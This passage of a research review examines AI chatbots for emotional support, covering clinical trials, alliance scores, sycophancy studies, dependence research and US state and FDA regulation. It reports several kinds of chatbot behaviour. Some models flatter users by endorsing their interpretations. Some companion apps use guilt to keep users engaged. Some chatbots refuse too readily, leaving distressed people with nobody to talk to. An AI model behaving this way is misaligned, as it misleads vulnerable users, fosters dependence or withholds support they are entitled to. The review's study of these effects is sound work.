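| McFadyen and colleagues | Limbic app | 6 weeks | −2.67 |
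| McFadyen and colleagues | Workbook | 6 weeks | −2.68 |

The figures for Kuta and colleagues' trial are estimates from their statistical model. The trials recruited different people, so comparing rows from different trials is risky. Still, people on Therabot's waiting list improved about as much as people with Limbic's app or workbook. Limbic's trial had no untreated group, so both of its groups might have improved as much without help. McFadyen and colleagues doubt this, because symptoms fell more than is typical on a waiting list and because people who spent longer on either the app or the workbook improved faster. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep up with exercises.

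McFadyen and colleagues also looked at which of the app's features were associated with improvement. People who did more "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explored a problem and then recommended a suitable exercise, improved more on anxiety and daily functioning. The number of messages people sent in "Let's Chat" did not predict improvement on any measure. This is the closest any of these trials comes to comparing guidance with emotional support, and it favours guidance, but the evidence is weak because people chose which features to use. Someone might open "Let's Chat" mostly on bad days, which would hide any benefit. The researchers, who work for Limbic, present the analysis as a source of hypotheses.

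Meta-analyses, which pool many trials, support a modest benefit from chatbots. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues cite one from 2025 by Zhang and colleagues, in which generative chatbots were associated with small but statistically significant reductions in depression and anxiety. They note that such analyses have not identified how the reductions come about. Kuta and colleagues cite pooled results from 2023 and 2024 that also show a benefit for depression but are inconsistent on well-being. Much of this evidence comes from older chatbots that choose from prepared replies, and a 2025 meta-analysis of studies of young people included only three generative chatbots.

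Kuta and colleagues also mention evidence that generative chatbots reduce symptoms more than rule-based ones, and are better at replying with empathy and building an alliance. We would expect this whether or not the relationship mattered, since a generative chatbot can fit both its advice and its sympathy to the person.

### Whether alliance scores go with improvement

If chatbots help users through the relationship they form, users who report a stronger alliance should improve more. Researchers have looked at this mainly in studies without a control group, which can show whether alliance and improvement are correlated but not whether the chatbot caused any improvement.

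Users of three purpose-built chatbots reported moderate alliances with them. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 users of Ash, an app from Slingshot AI. Their average alliance rating rose from 3.38 to 3.64 out of 5 over four weeks. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied 53 users of Clare, which people can text or talk to by phone. The average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.40 over about four weeks. Their bond score reached 3.60, above the 3.45 that researchers have proposed as the threshold for a strong alliance with a human therapist. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a prototype from Spring Health with 125 people, who rated the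 alliance just above the middle of the scale after a week.

These averages are probably biased in the chatbots' favor, because people who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it. Clare had 348 active users at the start, but only 21 met the criteria for the eight-week analysis. The Ash study included only people who answered questionnaires at both the start and week four, and half of them had spent more than 39 hours on the app in between. Spring Health's testers could earn up to $275. Three of the four researchers on the Ash study work for its maker, and most of Graupensperger's team work for Spring Health.

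In the Clare study, alliance correlated only weakly with depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety, at 0.20 or weaker for each. The sample of 53 people was too small to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero or from the 0.28 found in human therapy. The number of messages people sent is also an unclear guide to the relationship. Clare users who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance, while Ash users who sent more reported a slightly stronger one. The Ash users who sent more messages did not improve more in sleep, relationships, life satisfaction or how often they left the house.

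The Spring Health study has the most direct evidence on feeling heard. After a week, people who felt heard and validated reported a stronger alliance, and this predicted alliance more strongly than any other experience the researchers compared. But a first impression of being heard was not significantly related to whether depression and anxiety improved over the two weeks. The first impressions that predicted improvement were that the chatbot was professional (r = −0.25, where a negative figure means symptoms fell further), that its replies were personalised (r = −0.29), and that it understood the person's concerns and needs (r = −0.22).

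This could mean that feeling heard creates a bond without relieving symptoms, while advice that fits the person does relieve them. But Roos and colleagues count understanding as part of feeling heard, so the study does not fully separate feeling heard from guidance. Two weeks is also a short time, and the statistically significant correlations were small.

### Tasks, goals and bond on Reddit

A much larger study, of Reddit posts about chatbots, also suggests that bond is the least important part of the alliance. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) covers 5,126 posts from 47 mental health forums in which people described using AI for emotional support or therapy, or asked others about it. LLMs labelled each post for whether the AI helped with therapeutic tasks, whether it fitted the person's goals, whether the person felt a strong or weak bond with it, and whether the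 post was positive or negative about AI. The researchers checked the labels against 100 posts they had labelled themselves.

People's attitudes were strongly associated with the tasks and goals parts of the alliance, but only weakly with bond. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and 0.12 for bond. Emotional support was the most common reason for using AI, given in 18% of posts, so the weak association with bond is not explained by these people wanting only information.

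Part of the gap comes from how the posts were labeled. A post counted as aligned on tasks if the AI was helping with things like reflection, coping or journaling. Someone who writes that a chatbot is helping them cope will nearly always be positive about it, so the task and attitude labels partly measure the same thing. Strong bonds also appeared in posts by people who regretted how attached they had become, which weakened the association between bond and positive attitudes. The result is therefore good evidence that a bond alone doesn't make people satisfied. A bond may still help when the tasks and goals are right, and Bordin would have expected all three to work together. The posts are also not reliable evidence of whether anyone's symptoms improved.

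### What an alliance score means when one party is a program

Researchers usually measure the alliance with a chatbot by taking a therapy questionnaire and replacing "my therapist" with the chatbot's name. This works well for some items. The carer can judge "We agree on what is important for me to work on" for either a therapist or Clare by checking it against the plan they made. It works less well for other items that Flückiger and colleagues quote, such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "My therapist and I respect each other."

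If the carer agrees that "Clare and I respect each other", they might believe that the program respects them, mean only that its messages are respectful, or simply like the app. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect expectations, satisfaction or a tendency to treat the program as human, rather than a partnership to which both sides contribute. The Spring Health results suggest that liking the app explains a large part of the scores, since people's alliance scores correlated at 0.81 with how acceptable they found it.

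In human therapy, researchers can check the patient's view of the alliance against ratings from the therapist and from observers who watch the sessions. These ratings predict outcomes about as well as the patient's own (correlations between 0.22 and 0.25). With a chatbot, observers could rate the transcripts, but there is no therapist to ask. A developer could have the model fill in the form, but it is unclear what its answers would measure.

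Therabot's users therefore rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rated theirs with their therapists. On the recipient account of emotional support, this is most of what matters. Someone who holds the provider account can accept the score and still say that half of the relationship is missing. The studies also define alliance differently. The Ash study measured it with a single statement about "mutually agreed upon goals", which does not mention a bond, so a user who treated Ash as a planner could have given it the highest rating.

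### A trial that could separate relationship from technique

Flückiger and colleagues say that nobody can randomly assign patients to a strong or weak alliance. This limit applies to human therapists, who cannot ethically withhold warmth from half of their patients and could not do so consistently if they tried. A developer, however, can make two versions of a chatbot that teach the same exercises but differ in warmth, without making either one unkind. De Freitas and colleagues made a similar comparison between an empathetic chatbot and plainer ones, though they studied loneliness rather than clinical symptoms.

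A trial could use four chatbots built on the same LLM:

| | Teaches CBT exercises | Open conversation, no exercises or advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm:** reflects feelings, remembers past troubles, asks how things went | Warm with technique | Warm only |
| **Plain:** polite and clear, but says little about feelings | Plain with technique | Neither |

Druart and colleagues say researchers should also keep constant the time people spend, the attention they get, and the app's look, notifications, and interactivity. Researchers should also describe all four chatbots to participants in the same words, then ask after the first session how much benefit people expect. Participants would rate the alliance and how heard they felt in the first week or two, before any large change in symptoms, and fill in symptom questionnaires for at least six months. A fifth group on a waiting list would show how many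 people recover without a chatbot. A sixth group, receiving the same CBT by text from therapists, would allow a fairer comparison of alliance scores than the outpatients Therabot was compared with.

If the warm chatbots reduced symptoms more than the plain ones, warmth would explain part of the improvement. If the two that teach exercises did better whether warm or plain, the exercises would be helping. If all four did equally well and beat the waiting list, attention or expectation would be the most likely explanation. The warm chatbots might also produce higher alliance scores without reducing symptoms any further, and there is a hint of this in the Spring Health results.

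Trials usually try to hold the therapeutic alliance constant, along with attention and expectation, so that any remaining benefit must come from the technique. This makes sense for a company that wants to know whether its exercises work, but it can't show whether the relationship itself helps.

The main obstacle is that detecting a small effect of warmth (d = 0.2) would take about 800 people who finish the trial, across all four chatbot groups. If technique works partly through the bond, as Bordin proposed, warmth should help more when the chatbot also teaches exercises. Detecting an extra benefit of the same size would take about four times as many people. Warmth and technique are also hard to separate completely. Cao and colleagues' dizzy patient felt respected because of an explanation, and some participants would probably feel heard by the plain chatbot for the same reason.

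### Support, relief and lasting change

Mahat-Shamir and colleagues argue that even a well-designed trial may measure the wrong outcome. They distinguish three things that people tend to confuse. Perceived support is close to feeling heard, whatever the source. Symptom regulation is a short-term reduction in distress, anxiety or depression. Psychological change is a more lasting shift in how people experience themselves, other people and their inner lives.

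When the carer cried over a chatbot's reply and then slept, that was perceived support. If the carer's PHQ-9 score fell by four points over the next month, that would be symptom regulation. If a year later the carer no longer believed that a good son or daughter never gets angry, and could ask the sister for help without shame, that might be psychological change. Each could happen without the others. The carer could feel supported every night and stay depressed, or become less depressed because the mother moved into a care home.

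Mahat-Shamir and colleagues suspect that chatbots mainly provide the first two, because they mirror people without offering an outside view. The trials are consistent with this, but only because they measured little else. None of the studies of Therabot, ChatMind, Limbic, Ash, Clare or Spring Health's prototype followed people for more than eight weeks, and a questionnaire about symptoms over the past two weeks would not detect a change in how the carer thinks about anger.

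The researchers concede this and call it an "open empirical question" whether chatbots can produce lasting change. They also say that support and relief could lead to deeper change, for example by giving someone the confidence to seek help, though they expect this to depend on the person's circumstances and on whether other care is available. Limbic's trial offers limited evidence on this possibility. People who used the app became more willing to try therapy with a human, but so did people who used the workbook, by a similar amount.

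The same standard would be hard for human therapists to meet. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that many therapies aim mainly to reduce symptoms. Flückiger and colleagues' benchmark is also mostly evidence about symptom regulation, because most of the outcomes behind it were symptom scores, general ratings of improvement or whether patients dropped out. A few of the studies used a questionnaire on interpersonal problems, and the alliance predicted those scores about as well as it predicted the other outcomes (r = 0.22). Mahat-Shamir and colleagues would combine such questionnaires with repeated interviews about how people see themselves and get on with others. Chatbot trials could do the same if they followed people for a year or more.

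## Comfort, agreement and the effects of repeated use

Alliance scores and symptom questionnaires don't measure whether a chatbot's comforting replies were fair or accurate. A reply can comfort the carer by acknowledging a feeling, or by agreeing about who was to blame for the evening. Either can leave the carer feeling heard, but agreement can also mislead. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may get a lot of agreement.

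### Validating a feeling and endorsing an interpretation

Suppose the carer writes, "My sister cancelled her visit again. She doesn't care what happens to us." The carer knows how disappointed they feel but is guessing at the sister's motives. A chatbot could reply, "You were counting on that visit, so of course you feel let down." This validates the feeling without taking a position on the sister. Or it could reply, "You deserve so much better. She clearly doesn't care about either of you." This endorses the carer's interpretation, although the chatbot has only the carer's account.

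The reply that sides with the carer may feel more supportive, but it may also make the carer less likely to ring the sister, who might have had a good reason to cancel and could take the mother for a weekend.

Endorsement is sometimes fair. If the sister had said that she wanted nothing more to do with their mother, the model could reasonably agree that she had let the carer down. Endorsement becomes sycophancy when the model would have agreed whatever the facts were. Comfort can also depend on disagreement. "I feel like a monster" is an interpretation too, and the kindest response is to dispute it.

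### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured how often an LLM does each of these things. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for advice three times each, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other LLMs then scored the replies for nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. The table shows how much each role changed the scores compared with no special instruction, in standard deviations.

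| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies with each behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soothe** | Validating feelings, calming intense emotion, affirming the person's worth | 80% to 93% | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| **Reframe** | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing a judgement of blame | 68% to 85% | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| **Endorse** | Agreeing about who is to blame, stating guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, intensifying the emotion | 19% to 40% | +0.21 | −0.10 |

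GPT-5.6's replies were more soothing when it took the role of either a friend or a therapist. It agreed more and reframed less as a friend, and did the reverse as a therapist. Endorse scores were almost unrelated to Soothe scores (a correlation of 0.04), so the warmth of a reply is a poor guide to how much it agrees with the user.

The friend's extra endorsement was also easy to overlook, because it mostly meant accepting the writer's view of events and of who was to blame, while the emotional intensity of the replies hardly changed. The gap between friend and therapist was wider for venting posts than for requests for advice. People who were venting used more all-or-nothing language, so the model tended to agree most with the writers whose interpretations were probably least reliable.

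The scores describe what a reply does but do not measure whether the reply is appropriate. Telling a carer who lost their temper that they are not a monster counts as Reframe because it disputes a judgement of blame, and so would telling a carer who hit their mother that they did nothing wrong. Chi and colleagues also looked only at first replies and did not measure how they affected the people who wrote the posts.

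### Why ratings cannot certify good support

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 US adults to judge 90 of the replies for the same nine behaviours. Two annotators with training in counselling had already judged 60 of these replies. By majority, the public raters caught only 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both annotators had identified. When both annotators agreed that a behaviour in the Endorse group was absent, the raters agreed 86% of the time. The raters were therefore more likely to miss endorsement than to see it where the annotators had not.

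The sample is small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to judge and agreed only moderately about it. But both annotators had spotted all 30 cases, so these were probably among the clearer ones, and the raters had instructions to look for exactly this behaviour.

The raters' overall opinions did not reflect the difference either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the helpfulness of the friend's replies at 2.87, the therapist's at 2.78 and the uninstructed model's at 2.73. These differences were not statistically significant.

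A person in distress is probably less able than a stranger to notice that a reply is endorsing their view. If the carer already believes that the sister doesn't care, a reply that says so will seem perceptive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair a conflict than people who had used a non-sycophantic one. But they rated the sycophantic model's replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. That model mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

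Ratings fail to detect sycophancy and can also cause it. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, trace sycophancy to training that rewards replies people perceive as warm and empathic. If people can't tell warmth from agreement, that training will teach a model to agree with them as well as to be warm.

In most of the experiments where people preferred LLMs' replies to human ones, participants rated compassion, empathy or feeling heard, so the results can't show how much of the preference came from agreement. On the recipient account, a high rating is still good evidence that someone received emotional support, but it is poor evidence that the support was good for them, just as a patient's satisfaction with a prescription doesn't show that it was the right drug.

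### Three weeks with a sycophantic model

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how sycophantic support affects people's other relationships. Across the studies, 3,075 participants held 12,766 conversations with versions of GPT-4o. A sycophantic version supported the user's views, while a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

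In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important it was to get each of four kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people talked to the sycophantic or the neutral model about a problem and rated how much of each kind of support it gave them.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Sycophantic model rated above neutral model (d) |
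|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The first study suggests that what people want from AI roughly matches the guidance-only claim. They want information from AI as much as from a friend, but look to friends for care. The second shows that people can still feel cared for by a chatbot, and that a sycophantic one is better at providing care. However, participants did not find the sycophantic model's advice more informative.

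In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two models, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to. Those who used the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study lasted three weeks and analysed data from 1,364 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to a group that had no conversations with AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support is most likely to do harm in such cases.

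Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model as the weeks passed, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral model, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20), although they had not spent less time with other people. Feeling understood by the model did not measurably make them feel more understood by other people or more willing to accept that they might be wrong (intellectual humility).

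Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because participants had started to compare the people in their lives with the AI. The neutral group felt more understood by those people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the difference was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The size of this difference helped explain who was less satisfied. The researchers also tested the simpler explanation that the model had turned people against their friends. Among another 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more.

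The researchers created the neutral model by adding a second step that deleted validating or affirming language from its replies. This may have removed warmth, such as "of course you feel let down", along with agreement, such as "she clearly doesn't care". The study therefore cannot show whether agreement or warmth alone caused the effects. A better comparison would be a model that validated feelings without endorsing interpretations, as GPT-5.6 tended to do in the role of therapist.

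In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly to all three models without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging model were more likely to mention objective advice.

### A month of daily conversations

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice. People were also randomly assigned to discuss a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, an impersonal one, such as how history shaped technology, or a topic of their own choice.

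After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every participant used it and the time of year could have had the same effect. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. Emotional dependence here means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. But participants chose how long to talk, so it is unclear whether talking more made people lonelier or feeling lonelier led them to talk more.

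Participants were assigned to topic conditions at random, so the effects of topic are easier to interpret. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. These results fit poorly with the assumption that emotional conversations make people dependent.

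Participants who thought the chatbot expressed concern for them socialised more with other people at the end of the study. Those who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it, and those who saw it as a friend were more dependent and socialised less. These correlations are exploratory, but they suggest that a chatbot that seems concerned may be less risky than one that seems to share the user's distress.

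Shi and colleagues used the same trial to see whether people's choice of confidant changed. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI or a human, and they could choose both.

| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
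| Own choice | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

A month of impersonal conversations barely changed people's preferences, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone does not explain the shift. The more often the chatbot validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. None of the chatbot's other behaviours had as strong an association with this choice.

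The group with personal topics became keener to confide in ChatGPT but scored lower on dependence, so a preference for AI is not the same as dependence. Whether the shift is a loss depends on what the chatbot replaces. For Lily, whose parents blamed her for her breakup, a chatbot was probably better than talking to them. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would do, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone confided less in friends. It also excluded people who skipped too many daily tasks, leaving 981 of the 2,539 enrolled, so the results describe people willing to talk to a chatbot nearly every day.

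### Whether chatbots displace other people

The trial had no group without AI, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested what happens when people stop using it. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), saw more people in person and felt better supported. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

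Most of these people did not use ChatGPT for comfort. Of the participants, 84.4% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI.

The finding complicates the advice to use chatbots for guidance and people for comfort, because asking for guidance is one way people get comfort. If the carer rings the sister to ask how respite care works, the call may turn into an hour about how bad the week has been. A chatbot that fully answers the question removes the reason to ring. Guidance from a chatbot could therefore leave people with less emotional support, even if they never confide in it.

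The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew what they were giving up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. A larger share of the two-week group finished the study (86% compared with 74%), perhaps because they could earn much more. About 42% of the people who stopped for two weeks said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

Other studies disagree on whether AI companions displace human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users interact less with other people. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

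Design probably explains part of the disagreement. The same paper describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when people tried to say goodbye. The manipulation increased the time people spent with the apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared models that sought a relationship with the user against models that avoided one, over 20 daily sessions. *Tailored to you* reports that the relationship-seeking models had some effect on how attached people became. In its own five-day trial of relationship advice, people's sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew personal details about them. Developers can therefore limit attachment by building models that don't seek a relationship, but they probably can't prevent it just by withholding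 memory.

### People in crisis

A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when someone is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a person expresses a distorted belief, the chatbot affirms it, and the person returns more confident in it. They cite evidence that models favour agreement over accuracy, but present parts of their account as untested hypotheses.

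OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares came to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The figures don't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

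Developers have reduced these failures. In deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed on what counted as undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no exact standard for a model to meet. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as an area where its safeguards needed strengthening, which matters for people who return to the same conversation for weeks. The company later estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

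Stricter safeguards also have a drawback, because a chatbot that refuses too readily may leave someone with nobody to talk to. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who showed strong emotion to a chatbot, met a refusal, and felt "you lost your last chance to talk to people".

### Whether these effects are a reason for people to avoid chatbots

Most of the effects are small. Sycophancy lowered satisfaction with social life by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects add up across hundreds of millions of users, but so do small benefits, such as the comfort of a good reply at two in the morning. The more serious worry is that the averages hide large effects on a few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional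 Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. However, in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies the harm was no greater for people with weaker social ties. No experiment described here lasted longer than a few weeks, so it is unknown whether the effects grow or fade over years.

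A second reply is that these are faults of sycophantic models, and developers can build better ones. In Chi and colleagues' study, an instruction as short as "you are a licensed therapist" made replies more soothing than the default and reduced endorsement, which is good evidence that comfort does not have to come with agreement. Developers could also check each reply for strong endorsement before sending it. But users may not want the better model. More than half of the people who tried three styles chose the sycophantic one, so offering a choice of personalities is unlikely to solve the problem. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may also lose customers to competitors.

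Human confidants also collude, as in what psychologists call "co-rumination", where friends go over a problem again and again, supporting each other while keeping their attention on what is wrong. GPT-5.6 gave more endorsement when Chi and colleagues told it to be a friend, which suggests it had learned that friends do this. It would be unfair to hold a chatbot to a standard that many friends fail if the alternative is one of those friends.

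*Tailored to you* cites a comparison in which several LLMs gave more sycophantic advice than people did. Those people were strangers recruited online, who have less reason than a friend to take someone's side, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more sycophantic LLMs are than friends. But friends differ from chatbots in ways that limit the harm of agreeing. The carer's friend gets tired of hearing about the sister and may know her too. After agreeing that the sister doesn't care, the friend could run into her and learn that she cancelled because she was ill.

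## How laws and health services divide the work

Most American laws on chatbots and therapy regulate who may offer therapy, so they rarely follow the line between guidance and emotional support. They start from the fact that a therapist who always took the carer's side could have to answer to a licensing board, while a friend who did so would break no rule.

### The Illinois law

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in 2025, prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation.

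Licensed professionals may use AI, but they may not let it interact with clients in "therapeutic communication". The Act defines this as any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. It lists five examples:

- interacting with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts, emotions or experiences
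- providing guidance, therapeutic strategies or interventions
- offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy in response to distress
- working with clients on goals or treatment plans
- giving behavioural feedback

The list includes both guidance and emotional support, so a therapist in Illinois may not hand the carer over to a chatbot for either a breathing exercise or comfort.

The Act still treats guidance and comfort a little differently. AI may draft recommendations or a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves them, but the Act has no similar provision for comfort. Therapists also may not use AI to detect emotions or mental states, which seems to rule out software that flags from a transcript that the carer sounds ashamed.

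AI may handle scheduling and billing, keep records and therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data, and find referrals. If it works from recorded or transcribed sessions, the client must receive written notice and give consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help or educational materials that do not claim to be therapy. It describes peer support as "encouragement, understanding, and guidance" from people with lived experience. One carer may therefore give another both emotional support and guidance without a licence. A chatbot has no lived experience, so it probably cannot count as a peer, but it might count as a self-help resource. The law firm HeplerBroom advises companies that offer AI for self-help not to claim that it provides therapy or mental health services.

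The Act probably allows a carer's conversation with ChatGPT, because the carer is not in a clinical setting and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy. Some doubt remains because the Act's definition of "therapy" includes any service provided to "improve an individual's mental health".

The Act therefore separates professional treatment from everything else. It requires the professional to keep full responsibility for whatever the AI produces, which is closest to the argument that emotional support needs a listener who is accountable. But Illinois also applies this requirement to guidance, while defenders of the guidance-only claim do not.

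### Other American states

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as the states that followed Illinois and Nevada. Their laws differ in what they forbid, and Utah has been more permissive.

| State | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and AI may not communicate therapeutically with their clients | In force since 2025 |
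| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on how licensed therapists use AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Tennessee | No AI that advertises or presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | In force since July 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy, and they may not let AI make independent treatment decisions | Takes effect in January 2027 |
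| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal if they disclose that they are AI | In force since 2025 |

Colorado's law is similar to Illinois's. Gretchen Rydin, a state representative quoted by Digital Health Insights, says that patients mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy and that the law allows professionals to use AI for administration.

Tennessee's law restricts what a chatbot may claim to be. A chatbot there may comfort a carer and recommend respite care, as long as it does not pose as a therapist. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho has a similar law. These laws address deception and do not settle whether a machine can give support.

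Utah regulates companies' conduct. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* describes the state's ban on targeting ads based on what users write. Companies also get a legal defence if they can document safeguards that include involving a licensed therapist in development and putting users' safety ahead of engagement.

Twelve states had passed separate laws for companion chatbots by the middle of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). These laws commonly require the chatbot to remind users that it is an AI, in some states every three hours, and to refer people in crisis to services such as the 988 lifeline.

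Colorado and Rhode Island have both kinds of law, so a company there may offer the carer an AI companion but not an AI therapist to treat the carer's depression. This is nearly the reverse of the guidance-only claim. The distinction makes sense as a rule about professional services, but it would be odd as a judgement about what machines can do.

### The FDA and intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that software intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition is a device, while software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not. The agency also chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk devices, such as software that gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day"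 when they feel anxious, or software that gives information, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction.

The FDA regulates these functions more lightly because they are unlikely to hurt anyone, rather than because they give guidance. An app that offers only comfort can also avoid review if its maker sells it for general well-being. Most mental health apps avoid review this way, however people use them.

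In November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about generative AI for mental health. According to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, although these are what most people confide in. The members discussed a hypothetical patient with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try a prescription chatbot at home.

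The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that committee members expected a therapy device based on a large language model to give people earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They were more comfortable with using the device for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They also worried that it would miss cues a human therapist would notice, and that patients would form unhealthy one-sided relationships with it.

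The committee doubted that waiting lists were good controls for trials of these devices. The FDA's paper describes a stricter design, in which the control matches the treatment in everything but the "specific therapeutic element". Using this design to test a chatbot requires deciding whether its warmth is part of that element.

The FDA had still not settled its approach in late 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker from the app maker Veisund, checked the agency's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. In August the agency asked for feedback on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to the law firm Katten, the paper would sort devices by clinical significance and by autonomy, meaning how much they do without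 a clinician. Neither measure separates guidance from support. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

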